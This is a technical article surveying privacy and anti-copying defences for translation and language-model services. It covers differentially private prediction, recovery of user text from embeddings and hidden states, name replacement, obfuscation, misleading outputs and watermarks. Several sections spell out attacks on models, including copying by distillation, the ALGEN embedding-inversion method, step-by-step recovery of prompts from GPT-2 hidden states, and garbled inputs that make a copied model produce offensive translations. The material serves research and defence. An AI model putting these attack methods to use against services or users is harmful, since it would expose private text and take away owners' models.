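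The researchers tried this on four datasets, including the mushrooms and a collection of spam e-mails, with Zheng and colleagues' defence set to Δ = 1/8 and ε = 1. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 80% of test cases in every dataset, almost as often as copies of undefended models did.

However, ε = 1 adds much less noise than ε = 0.01. It makes only 16% of answers in the zone false, and the majority of five independent answers is right about 97% of the time. At ε = 0.01, flooding can still succeed, but a copier needs roughly 540 independent answers to be right 95% of the time.

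Zheng and colleagues had also anticipated repeated queries. For each query in the zone, their software stores the noisy answer and returns it if the query is repeated, so exact repeats reveal nothing new. Yan and colleagues don't discuss this cache. It probably offers little protection, since a copier can change the last decimal of one input to create a new query that almost always has the same true answer.

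Zheng and colleagues describe their protection as holding for any number of queries, but their definition compares only two answers at a time, and a copier can combine thousands of answers.

### Noise that increases as the model leaks

In response to their own attack, Yan and colleagues proposed a monitor that estimates how much the service has already revealed. It measures how closely each query and its answer correlate with the training data, then subtracts what earlier queries had disclosed. If $L_i$ is the estimated leak before query $i$, $L_t$ the most that the owner will tolerate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{left}}$ the remaining privacy budget, the next answer gets

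$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{3\,\varepsilon_{\text{left}}}{2 L_t}\sqrt{1 - \frac{L_i}{L_t}}$$

Both the budget and the square root shrink as queries arrive, so the noise increases. When the leak reaches the limit, ε is zero and each answer in the zone is as random as a coin toss.

The defence held the copies' accuracy to between 50% and 60%, which is not much better than guessing. The service's own accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the tolerated leak. Yan and colleagues say the defence slows the attack but does not eliminate it.

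The monitor's alarm also goes off somewhat late. In a test on the spam classifier, the owner set it to go off when a copy reached 60% accuracy, but the copy had reached 69.9% by the time it did. An older warning system reacted even later, at 89.9%.

A larger problem is deciding whose queries to count. Zheng and colleagues had already objected to monitoring because customers may collude. To guard against collusion, the provider has to pool everyone's queries, which leads to false alarms and can end the service early. On a popular service, honest customers would use up most of the budget, and everyone would get noisier answers.

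### Why translation has no boundary to blur

Zheng and colleagues left classifiers with more than two possible answers to future work. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so there is a boundary between every pair of words that could compete for a place in the sentence. Many of these choices are also between equally good options, such as "begin" and "start". If the service randomises only the close calls, the customer still gets a good translation and the copier still gets good training data. (A provider could choose among alternatives in order to mislead the copier, but that is a different defence and does not need differential privacy.)

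The defence also relies on copiers sending unusual queries, but Wallace and colleagues needed only ordinary sentences. A zone that covered a copier's queries would therefore cover customers' queries too.

Even finding the zone would be difficult, because the software can add an eighth to a number but has no equivalent way to move a sentence by a fixed small distance. The test already takes 226 extra runs of a very small model for the mushroom data, which has 113 input values.

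### Choosing a translation at random

The exponential mechanism is a form of differential privacy better suited to a long list of possible answers. It gives each answer $y$ a score $u(y)$ and picks one at random with probability

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon u(y) / 2\Delta u}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\varepsilon u(y') / 2\Delta u}}$$

where the sensitivity $\Delta u$ is the most that one record can change any score. Better answers are more likely, but every answer on the list has some chance.

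Suppose a model considers three translations of a sentence. A good one scores 1.0, an acceptable alternative 0.9, and a wrong one 0.2. The sensitivity is 1.

| Translation | Score | Probability at ε = 1 | Probability at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Acceptable | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.0002 |

At ε = 1, the customer gets the wrong translation about one time in four. At ε = 20, this almost never happens, but the factor $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the guarantee for that single answer is practically worthless.

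Language models already choose tokens in a similar way, using a standard setting called temperature that controls how often they pick less likely tokens. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains that limiting a model's scores to a fixed range and sampling at temperature $2\Delta u/\varepsilon$ is mathematically the same as the exponential mechanism. In the example, the temperature would be 2 at ε = 1 and 0.1 at ε = 20.

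A provider can get much better answers for the same ε by lowering the sensitivity. The usual method is to split the private data into separate parts, train a model on each, and average their scores. Each record can then affect only one model, so with 80 models it can change the average by at most 1/80. The probabilities that required ε = 20 in the example then require only ε = 0.25. This protects the people in the training data but does not protect the owner's model.

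### The privacy cost of millions of answers

At ε = 0.1 per answer, the 4,468,840 translations behind a WMT14 copy add up to about 447,000. The tighter rule, advanced composition, gives this total for $k$ answers:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

With δ at one in a million, this is about 48,000, which is no more useful as a guarantee.

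To keep the total ε at 10 under the same rule, the provider would have to limit each answer to an ε of about 0.0007. The three translations in the example would then be almost equally likely. Splitting the data among 80 models would barely help, and making the good translation as likely as it was at ε = 20 would take more than 28,000 separately trained models.

Private training avoids this problem because its total ε is fixed when training ends.

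The composition rules, however, count the worst-case privacy loss for every answer. Most of a translation model's output for common words would be the same without any particular client's data, so the actual loss is often much smaller. Language model researchers have tried to exploit this difference.

### What private prediction has cost language models

The simplest method mixes the model's probabilities with pure chance. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, keep a share $\lambda$ of the model's prediction and spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary $V$. For $T$ tokens, the privacy loss is

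$$\varepsilon = T \ln\left(\frac{1 + (|V| - 1)\lambda}{1 - \lambda}\right)$$

They tested this on a two-billion-parameter model that fills in missing words. Its perplexity was more than 40% higher, and so worse, at ε ≤ 60, and the model was unusable at ε ≤ 50. They consider the trade-off reasonable at somewhat higher values of ε, but the privacy guarantee weakens as $e^{ε}$ grows, and $e^{60}$ is already a 27-digit number.

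The formula gives an even worse result for translation. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and $\lambda$ = 0.9, a sentence of 25 tokens has an ε of about 315. The service would also draw about one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary, which would put two or three nonsense tokens in each sentence.

*MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy in medical question answering, uses a method closer to the noisy yes-or-no answer. At each step the software takes the model's $K$ most likely tokens and either keeps the first choice or substitutes one of the others. With five candidates and ε = 1 per token, it keeps the first choice only 40% of the time. Keeping it 99% of the time requires an ε of about 6 per token, or about 150 for a 25-token sentence.

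A shortlist of this kind can break the differential privacy guarantee for training data. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) point out in *InvisibleInk* that removing one private text can push a token off the list. The token's probability then drops to zero, and no finite ε bounds that change. They avoid the problem by choosing the list with a public model that has never processed the private texts.

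A public model can also improve the answers themselves. In *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) divided a private dataset into 80 parts and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. For every token, their software picks a few of the fine-tuned models at random and mixes each one's predictions with those of the original GPT-2, giving the fine-tuned models as much weight as the privacy limit allows. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token from the result.

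| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.63 |
| Private prediction, ε = 8 | 31.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.11 |

Private prediction kept about half the benefit of fine-tuning and did slightly better than DP-SGD at the same ε. It can also solve the problem of recurring names, because its guarantee covers the removal of a whole part of the data. A provider can therefore protect everything a person wrote by keeping all of that person's text in one part.

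But the ε of 8 covers only 1,024 tokens, or about 40 translated sentences. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens, still only about 330 sentences, increased perplexity by a modest 1.6 points. The researchers call this query budget perhaps the method's biggest limitation. When it runs out, the service must stop answering or let the guarantee weaken.

In a follow-up the same year, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) calculated the privacy loss from the models' actual predictions instead of assuming the worst case. They also made the software use only the public model when its prediction differed too much from those of the private models. This let them make almost 100,000 predictions at an ε of about 5.25, with better perplexity than DP-SGD at ε = 8.

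That is enough for about 4,000 sentences, while the WMT14 copy took more than a thousand times as many. The provider also knows this kind of ε only after giving the answers, and publishing it can itself reveal something about the data. The switch to the public model could also make translations worse, since the models are likely to disagree most about a client's unusual product names and technical terms, which are the reason for using the client's data.

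Vinod and colleagues studied a related task, in which a model writes new text based on private documents included in the request. They limit only the difference between the model's scores with and without a private document, so the model's general knowledge of the language uses none of the privacy budget. On hospital discharge summaries at ε = 10, their method needs 8 to 16 model runs per token, while an earlier method needed 64 to 128 for similar quality. The generated summaries scored 71% to 74% on a measure of resemblance to real ones, compared with 68.6% for a model that used no private documents, so the private documents improved the text only slightly.

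A translation service that consults a client's example translations for each request could use the same technique. But Vinod and colleagues gave each new text its own batch of documents, so the privacy losses did not add up from one text to the next. If a service consulted the same examples for every request, the privacy loss would grow with each one.

None of these experiments involved translation, where the methods would probably have an added drawback because they depend on sampling tokens at random, while translation services normally choose the most probable wording. Flemings and colleagues warn that greedy decoding could leak more than their analysis allows for.

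### Using a limited number of noisy answers

A provider can avoid the growing privacy loss by training a second model on a fixed set of noisy answers and releasing that model. Demelius and colleagues describe a method called PATE, in which several teacher models, each trained on separate private data, label a set of public examples. The provider adds noise to the teachers' combined answers and trains a student model on the results, using distillation as a copier would. Because of the post-processing property, the released student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss.

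The method was designed for classifiers with few possible answers. Flemings and colleagues note that in text generation, adding noise to the combined probabilities of a whole vocabulary does too much damage. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) instead uses random sampling to produce artificial documents that imitate a private collection. A translation provider could in principle produce artificial sentence pairs this way and train its public service on them.

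Theory suggests that a service can't avoid the data requirements of private training by adding noise to its answers instead. According to *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023), a classifier that answers an unlimited number of queries using only its original training set needs at least as much data as private training does. The paper proposes letting the classifier learn from the queries as well, but its answers could then reveal what earlier customers had sent, so the queries need protection too.

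## The case for protecting the user's text before it is sent

With private training or noisy answers, the provider still receives the user's text. Someone who needs a contract or a medical letter translated may not want to rely on the provider to protect it. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage*, Wei Shao and colleagues cite a leak at the Norwegian oil company Statoil, where a large amount of private information was exposed through online translation tools. The leak led some financial institutions to ban their employees from using such tools.

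Users who don't want to trust the provider have to change the text on their own device before sending it. The device can send numbers instead of words, but attackers can often turn the numbers back into text. It can add noise, which protects the text but tends to change its meaning. Or it can replace the sensitive names, which preserves most of the translation quality but leaves the rest of the sentence readable.

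### Turning embeddings back into text

Language models represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for tokens with similar meanings. Some models also compute a single embedding for a whole sentence. A user's device could compute the embeddings and send only those to a server, which would do the rest of the computation.

An attacker can read such embeddings by training an inversion model. The attacker collects ordinary sentences, gets the target model's embedding for each one, and trains a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding, one token at a time. The training is much like that of a copying attack, except that the input is the embedding instead of the source sentence.

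In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier attack of this kind on five embedding models. The attack recovered between 26% and 51% of the names and other named entities in a set of casual conversations, but only 12% to 17% in sentences from Wikipedia. The conversations contain 1,425 different named entities, compared with 46,567 in the Wikipedia set, which probably explains much of the difference.

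That attack used more than 130,000 training sentences for the conversations alone. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of embeddings an attacker needs from the target to 1,000 or fewer. The attacker first trains a decoder on embeddings from their own model, using 150,000 public sentences, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker then needs a few leaked sentences together with the target's embeddings of them, and computes a matrix that converts one model's embeddings into the other's:

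$$W = E_V^{+} E_A$$

Each row of $E_V$ is the target's embedding of a leaked sentence, and the same row of $E_A$ is the attacker's embedding of it. The attacker uses the pseudo-inverse $E_V^{+}$ to compute $W = E_V^{+}E_A$, the least-squares linear map from the target's embeddings to the attacker's. To recover the text behind a new embedding $e$, the attacker computes $eW$ and passes the result to the decoder.

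Chen and colleagues scored the recovered text with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, the attack scored about 41 on two commercial embedding models from OpenAI. With the same number of pairs, an older method scored below 20 on the models they tried. The decoder scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings, so the conversion step loses fairly little.

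In one example, the original text advertises flights from "Hermosillo (Mexico)" and the recovered text has "Las Vegas (Mexico)", with the rest almost unchanged. The attack recovers general content better than specific names, although it reproduced some sentences word for word. When an attack model trained on English was given French embeddings, it often produced an English version of the French text, so an attacker may not need to know the user's language.

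With a single leaked pair, the attack scores about 10, which Chen and colleagues also call partly successful. This is weak evidence, because random embeddings score 7. With one pair, $W$ turns every new embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder receives almost no information about which sentence it is decoding.

They tested several defences and concluded that none adequately protects the text while keeping the embeddings useful. Shuffling the numbers in each embedding lowered the attack's score on one OpenAI model only from 38 to 34, probably because the attacker's matrix can undo a fixed rearrangement. Random noise strong enough to lower the score to 21 also reduced accuracy on a three-way classification task from 74.5% to 49.5%. But their results for local differential privacy are much better than their conclusion implies.

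### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A device could instead run several layers of the model and send the resulting hidden states, the intermediate values that the model computes for each token. These look even less like text, but mathematicians have proved that for language models such as GPT-2, under mild conditions, different inputs never produce the same hidden states, so the original text is always recoverable in principle.

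Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did this for the final layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. Their attacker knows the model's parameters, as a provider would, and doesn't need to train an inversion model. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore recover the text one token at a time:

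1. Start with the embedding of a random token.
2. Adjust it gradually until the model produces nearly the same hidden state as the leaked one.
3. Find the real tokens with the most similar embeddings and run the model on each in turn.
4. Keep the first one that reproduces the leaked hidden state, then move to the next position.

The attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. A faster reference method, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token.

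The slower method failed mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. It almost always recovered proper nouns, digits and technical terms. Unlike the attack on sentence embeddings, it is therefore most reliable on the words a user would want to hide.

Słowikowski and Majewski used short English prompts and tested no defences. They leave open whether the attack works on models with a separate encoder and decoder, the usual design for translation. Services that translate with a language model use the left-to-right design that Słowikowski and Majewski studied.

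### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy applies the noise on the user's side, before anyone else receives the data. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies it if, for any two possible texts $x$ and $x'$ and any set $O$ of outputs,

$$P[\mathcal{M}(x) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(x') \in O]$$

The survey on embarrassing subjects uses local differential privacy. Local differential privacy is far more demanding than private training because it has to hide the difference between any two texts, not only the effect of one record.

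Researchers therefore often use a weaker form of differential privacy that replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\, d(x, x')$, where $d$ measures how different the texts $x$ and $x'$ are. Someone who sees the output may be able to tell that a message concerns medicine and not football, but should have trouble distinguishing it from a similar medical message.

Chen and colleagues used this weaker form. On a sentiment test with ε = 12, it lowered the text-recovery score for one embedding model from 25.1 to 6.8. A classifier trained on the noisy embeddings kept its accuracy of 89.5%. Chen and colleagues still count the remaining score as a privacy risk, but random embeddings score 6.6, so the defence appears to have stopped this attack. The test had only 200 sentences, and an attack designed for noisy embeddings might do better.

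Noise added to a user's text does more damage to translation than to sentiment classification, because a translation has to get nearly every fact in a sentence right, not just one. Suppose a user writes "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the noise changes "penicillin" to "aspirin". A classifier that sorts medical letters from legal ones would still be correct. A translation service would translate the wrong sentence fluently and faithfully, and a user who can't read the target language couldn't detect the error. Noise that favours similar words makes such errors harder to spot, because the altered sentence still makes sense.

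Longer sentences make this worse. If the device has a 5% chance of replacing each word with a random one, a 20-word sentence arrives intact only about 36% of the time. Even with that much noise, ε for the whole sentence is in the hundreds, as it was when the service mixed random tokens into its answers.

Shao and colleagues tested local differential privacy on translation between Chinese and English. The user's device added noise to the token embeddings, sent them to the server, and then used a local model to remove the effect of the noise from the result. From Chinese to English, the BLEU score fell from 22.8 to 18.5 on news and from 47.4 to 44.6 on financial text. These losses are smaller than expected from the arithmetic, but the paper doesn't report ε, so we can't tell from the scores how much protection the user got. The paper also counts the exposure of private words as zero, which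 is hard to accept without testing it with an inversion attack.

### Replacing names before translation

Their work focuses mainly on a simpler method, in which the device replaces the private terms, has the service translate the rest, and then puts the real terms back. They built a benchmark for it from three sets of Chinese–English sentence pairs: 1,928 from the WMT18 translation contest, 1,964 from WMT20, and 1,744 from public financial reports. Annotators marked the private terms in each sentence, counting only people, places, organisations, times and quantities.

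The benchmark measures translation quality with BLEU and a similar score based on runs of characters. It measures privacy with an exposure rate,

$$\text{PER} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{private tokens sent}}{\text{private tokens in the source}} + \frac{\text{private tokens returned}}{\text{private tokens in the reference}}\right)$$

which counts private tokens in both the text that reaches the server and the translation that the server produces. A rate of 0 means that none appeared in either.

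Shao and colleagues compared three ways for the device to replace a name: with a random name of the same type, with one from a short list of common names, or with a numbered tag. An ordinary translation model can handle random names, but they retrained the model for the short list and the tags. The table gives BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation when the user has marked every private term, so that the exposure rate is 0.

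| Substitute | WMT18 | WMT20 | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no protection) | 22.8 | 27.0 | 47.4 |
| Random name | 18.9 | 23.4 | 43.8 |
| Name from a short list | 20.9 | 25.3 | 45.8 |
| Numbered tag | 20.8 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

Retraining roughly halves the loss, but only the provider can do it. A user who distrusts the provider and gets no help from it can use random names, with a loss of about four points.

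One of their examples is a Chinese sentence which reports that Iran has begun using advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium faster, in breach of its 2015 agreement with world powers. With the short list of names, the method works as follows:

1. The device finds the private terms, which include Iran, the year 2015, the date of the report, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which issued it.
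2. It replaces Iran with China, 2015 with 2005, and the agency with other United Nations bodies, and keeps a record of the changes.
3. The server receives a sentence accusing China of breaking a 2005 nuclear agreement, and translates it into English.
4. The device looks up the English for each real term in a table of phrases and puts it in place of the substitute.

The result is accurate but a little clumsy, with "released its report on 26" where a translator would write "on the 26th". The translation models preserved 96% to 98% of the substitutes, so the device could usually put the real terms in the right places. More errors came from the phrase table, which lacks many names.

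A second example contains a serious error: the final translation gives a sum of 100 billion yuan as "1000". The Chinese source writes the sum as 1,000 units of a hundred million. The device replaced both the number and the unit but restored only the number. A user who reads no Chinese could easily miss the mistake.

### What replacement leaves exposed

In the uranium example, the server never receives the word "Iran", but it receives mentions of centrifuges, enriched uranium and the nuclear agreement with world powers. Anyone who follows the news could guess the country. The exposure rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only the private terms and not the clues around them.

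Software that looks for names also misses some. When the researchers used a standard recognition tool instead of the annotators' marks, the exposure rate was 15% to 19% from Chinese to English and 20% to 26% in the other direction. A recogniser trained for the purpose lowered the Chinese-to-English rate on WMT18 to about 14%. Shao and colleagues consider roughly one exposed term in five acceptable, but one exposed mention is enough to reveal the name of a takeover target that a company wants to hide. If the software had an independent 20% chance of missing each mention, it would catch all ten mentions in a document only about 11% of the time. Real misses probably cluster on particular names, which would then be exposed throughout the document.

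The researchers also annotated the financial text for contextual privacy, marking phrases whose content links them to a private name. After this annotation, the exposure rate for Chinese-to-English translation with the numbered tags alone rose from 15% to 26%. A recogniser trained to find these phrases lowered the rate to 20%, but BLEU fell from 47.8 to 44.0, slightly below the score for local differential privacy.

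Replacing names does not provide differential privacy unless someone proves a guarantee for the whole procedure. Two sentences that differ only in an ordinary word, such as "centrifuges" instead of "tractors", always reach the server as different messages, and no finite ε allows that. A narrower guarantee could cover the names alone if the device chose each substitute independently of the original name. But the proof would also have to cover the software that recognizes names, because if that software finds common surnames and misses rare ones, whether a name is replaced depends on the name itself.

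### Hiding the vocabulary from the server

Several researchers have tried to disguise the whole text instead. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) broke one early scheme in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*. Some of the same researchers then proposed a replacement in *ObfusLM* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

In ObfusLM, the user has a copy of the original model and secretly renumbers its list of tokens. The user's software then groups tokens with similar embeddings and replaces each embedding with a noisy mixture of those in its group. The server receives the altered embeddings and runs the rest of the model. From then on, the user sends and receives only token numbers, and the user's software turns the reply into words using the secret list. This protects the output as well as the input, which is essential for translation because the output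 reveals the source.

The guarantee is called (k, ε)-anonymity. It uses the same inequality as local differential privacy but requires it to hold only between a token and a group of at least $k$ similar ones. An observer might learn that a sentence mentions a medicine but not which of ten medicines it is. Tokens that resemble no others, which could include parts of unusual names, don't get this protection.

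ObfusLM lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.1% on the same sentiment test that Chen and colleagues used. An attack that matches each altered embedding to the nearest original one recovered 20% of the tokens, and the correct token was among its top three guesses 42% of the time. Two methods that replace words under differential privacy had lower accuracies, at 84% and 79%, and higher recovery rates, at 74% and 47%.

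Lin and colleagues also tested text generation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring the output by its word overlap with reference answers. A stronger version, ObfusLM+, also scrambles the model's internal values.

| Dataset and method | Overlap score | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no protection | 75.5 | – |
| Alpaca, ObfusLM | 70.9 | 15% |
| Alpaca, ObfusLM+ | 66.1 | 0% |
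| Databricks, no protection | 70.3 | – |
| Databricks, ObfusLM | 57.2 | 24% |
| Databricks, ObfusLM+ | 49.0 | 0% |

The losses on Databricks, whose texts are longer, suggest the method may work poorly for translating documents. Nobody appears to have tested it on translation, where mixing the embeddings of similar words could cause the same kind of error as noise. The method also requires fine-tuning the altered model for each user, so it would suit a large client better than a visitor to a free web page. A newer method, *OSNIP* (2026), made attacks much less successful while keeping the model useful on 12 text generation and classification benchmarks.

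### Translating on the user's own computer

Encryption can hide the text completely by letting the server compute on data it can't read, but it is slow. Lin and colleagues cite work in which generating a single token took hundreds of seconds. Shao and colleagues tried a faster scheme that required changes to the translation model, and it scored 17.4 BLEU on WMT18, lower than with local differential privacy.

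Shao and colleagues got their best results by translating the text on the user's side and sending nothing. Qwen3-8B, a free language model, scored 23.5 on WMT18 and 52.4 on financial text, higher than the unprotected translation model on both. Using four data-centre graphics processors, it translated the 1,928 WMT18 sentences in about 30 minutes, or just under a second each. With the name-replacement methods, the user's share of the work took less than 30 seconds for the whole set. Shao and colleagues expect the cost of running large models locally to fall, and say this may change the direction of their research.

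The unprotected model in these tests was a standard Transformer trained in-house, so the scores aren't evidence that a free model can match the best commercial services.

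## The case for misleading, marking and detecting copiers instead

Private training protects the people in the training data, and replacing names protects the user, but neither stops anyone from copying the model. An owner mainly worried about copying can do without a privacy guarantee and try to make copying less worthwhile, or at least provable. In translation experiments, misleading answers lowered a copy's BLEU score by almost two points and the service's own by almost one. Hidden patterns in word choice also carried over into copies. The largest reduction in copying reported in 2026 came from a company that detects copiers and restricts what they can see. But the company sells general language models, and it denies copiers access to the model's reasoning, which an ordinary translation service doesn't show anyone.

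### Translations chosen to mislead a copy

Most sentences have several good translations, and some make worse training data than others. Wallace and colleagues designed a defence that returns a translation that is almost as good as the usual one but steers a copy's training in the wrong direction. They adapted it from prediction poisoning, an earlier defence against copying.

Let $g$ be the copy's gradient for the source sentence $x$ and the service's usual translation $y$, and $\tilde g$ its gradient for $x$ and some alternative translation $\tilde y$. The defence looks for the alternative with the lowest cosine similarity,

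$$\cos(g, \tilde g) = \frac{g \cdot \tilde g}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \tilde g \rVert}$$

which is the one whose gradient makes the largest angle with $g$. At an angle of zero, a small training step on the alternative moves the copy in the same direction as a step on the usual translation. At 90 degrees, the step brings the copy no closer to producing the usual translation, and at larger angles it moves the copy away from it.

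For each sentence, the service goes through these steps:

1. Translate the sentence as usual and compute the gradient $g$. The owner doesn't know the copy's parameters, so ten saved versions of a translation model, from ten different stages of its training, stand in for the copy.
2. Generate 100 alternative translations, 20 with each of five methods. Two of the methods are forms of beam search and three are forms of random sampling.
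3. Discard any alternative whose BLEU score against the usual translation is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
4. Compute the gradients of the remaining alternatives and choose the one that points furthest from $g$.
5. Return that alternative if its angle is larger than the average angle on a set of validation sentences. Otherwise, or if no alternative passed the threshold, return the usual translation.

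In one of their examples, the usual translation of a German sentence is "other places in the country had similar rooms". One alternative replaces "places" with "sites", which does no harm. Another begins "another place", which turns several places into one. It scores about 73 against the usual translation by the BLEU formula, so it would pass a threshold of 70. The threshold is based on how many words match, so it doesn't separate harmless synonyms from small factual errors.

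### What the misleading translations cost

Wallace and colleagues tested the defence on German-to-English translation of TED talks. In the result they highlight, the copy's score fell from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the service's own score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, so the service's lead grew from 0.1 points to 1.1. The defence does better than offering a worse model, which would have lowered both scores by about the same amount. But customers might not notice a one-point lead, and the defence gives them slightly worse translations.

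The defence had a clearer effect on how closely the copy resembled the service. Garbled inputs were also designed to make the copy produce offensive or threatening translations, and the table gives the share that worked on the service too.

| BLEU threshold | Inter-system BLEU | Garbled inputs that also worked on the service |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
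| 70 | 53.5 | 27% |

With a threshold of 80 or 70, the inter-system score fell below the 62.1 baseline for a retrained model. Some garbled inputs would work on both systems even without copying. Two models trained on separate halves of the data shared 11.5% of them. Using that share as a rough baseline, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the defence prevents 20% to 40% of the extra errors an attacker gains by having a copy.

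The defence requires much more computing. For every sentence, the service has to generate 100 extra translations and compute a gradient for each one that passes the threshold. If it does this separately for all ten stand-in models, it may have to compute up to 1,000 gradients for one sentence. Running these in parallel shortens the customer's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. For the 4.5 million sentences used to make a WMT14 copy, the service would have to generate almost 450 million alternatives. It would also have to do this for every customer unless it could tell who was copying.

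The test conditions probably favoured the defence. The copier trained a model of the same design as the service on the same source sentences, so the stand-in models predicted the copy's gradients well. A copier might be harder to mislead if they used a different design, or if they started from a model that already translates well, since its gradients would differ from those of a model learning from scratch.

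### Misleading reasoning instead of translations

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes, which avoids generating 100 complete alternatives.

Their method also uses a stand-in for the copier's model. The owner first computes the direction $v$ in which a small change to the stand-in's parameters $\theta$ would most increase its errors on some task, such as mathematics. Each possible next token $y_t$ then gets a score

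$$\Delta(y_t) = \frac{\log P_{\theta + hv}(y_t) - \log P_{\theta}(y_t)}{h}$$

where $h$ is a very small number. The score is high if the slightly worsened stand-in gives the token a higher probability than the normal stand-in does. Training a student to produce such a token moves it towards the worsened version. The protected model picks its next token with probability

$$P(y_t) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\tau} + \lambda\, \Delta(y_t)\right)$$

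where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The formula favours tokens that the model already considers likely and that would also harm a student.

Measuring the harm of each token directly would take a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary. The score above gives nearly the same result for all tokens at once, with only two runs of the stand-in. In the experiments, the stand-in had 3 billion parameters and the protected model 7 billion, so these two runs nearly doubled the computing per token.

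On maths problems, the protected model could still get 70% of the answers right while students trained on its reasoning did worse than before the training. To get the same effect with ordinary random sampling, the owner had to raise the temperature until the model's own accuracy fell to 20%. The defence still makes the model less accurate for customers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the trade-off at a drop of about 20% in the protected model's accuracy for a drop of about 40% in the student's.

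Libon and colleagues also show that whether antidistillation sampling appears to work depends on the assumed attacker. The original tests, like those of most similar defences, assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered answers. Small, realistic changes to the copier's budget or to the options in the provider's interface reversed the conclusion. They warn that relying on the narrower tests may give a provider or regulator a false sense of security.

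*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, stated in its title. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats antidistillation sampling and a related method as versions of one problem, in which the owner looks for the permitted changes that harm a student most. It also requires that the changes be hard to detect.

None of these experiments involved translation, where the method would be able to change less of the output without making it less useful. A customer who asks a maths question mainly needs the final answer, so odd reasoning before it does little harm. Translations are short, have fewer acceptable wordings, and consist entirely of text the customer intends to use.

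### Marking translations with word choices

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that the owner can test for. If a copier trains on watermarked translations, the copied model learns the pattern too.

Venugopal and colleagues proposed a watermark for translation in 2011, before neural models became standard. Their method converted the words of a translation into ones and zeros and treated a surplus of ones as the watermark. They meant it to help developers recognise machine-translated text and keep it out of their training data, not to catch copiers.

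*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a mark made of ordinary words. The owner chooses common adjectives and finds $M$ synonyms for each. A secret function then selects one word from each group, and the service always uses that word in place of the others, for example "outstanding" instead of "great". In another version, the function selects either the British or the American spelling of each word.

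To test a suspected copy, the owner has it translate some sentences and counts the words that belong to any of the groups. Let $n$ be that number and $k$ the number of times the copy used the secretly selected word. An innocent model should use the selected word with a probability of about $1/(M+1)$, so $k$ should follow a binomial distribution. The p-value is

$$p = 2 \min\big(P(X \ge k),\; P(X \le k)\big)$$

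where $X$ is the count for an innocent model. It gives the chance that an innocent model would produce a result at least this lopsided.

With two synonyms per adjective, a model that isn't a copy would use the selected word about a third of the time, or about 8 times in 24. If a suspected copy used it 22 times in 24, the p-value would be about 8 in a billion.

He and colleagues trained a German-to-English copy on each kind of marked translation and tested it on 200 sentences. The table includes two versions of the 2011 method, which they retested for comparison.

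| Mark | Share of choices that fit the mark | p-value | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | as expected by chance | above 0.1 | 30.3 |
| 2011 method, single words | 65% | below $10^{-4}$ | 29.6 |
| 2011 method, whole sentences | 54% | above 0.1 | 30.2 |
| British or American spelling | 100% | below $10^{-4}$ | 29.8 |
| One synonym per adjective | 87% | below $10^{-4}$ | 30.2 |
| Two synonyms per adjective | 92% | below $10^{-8}$ | 30.1 |

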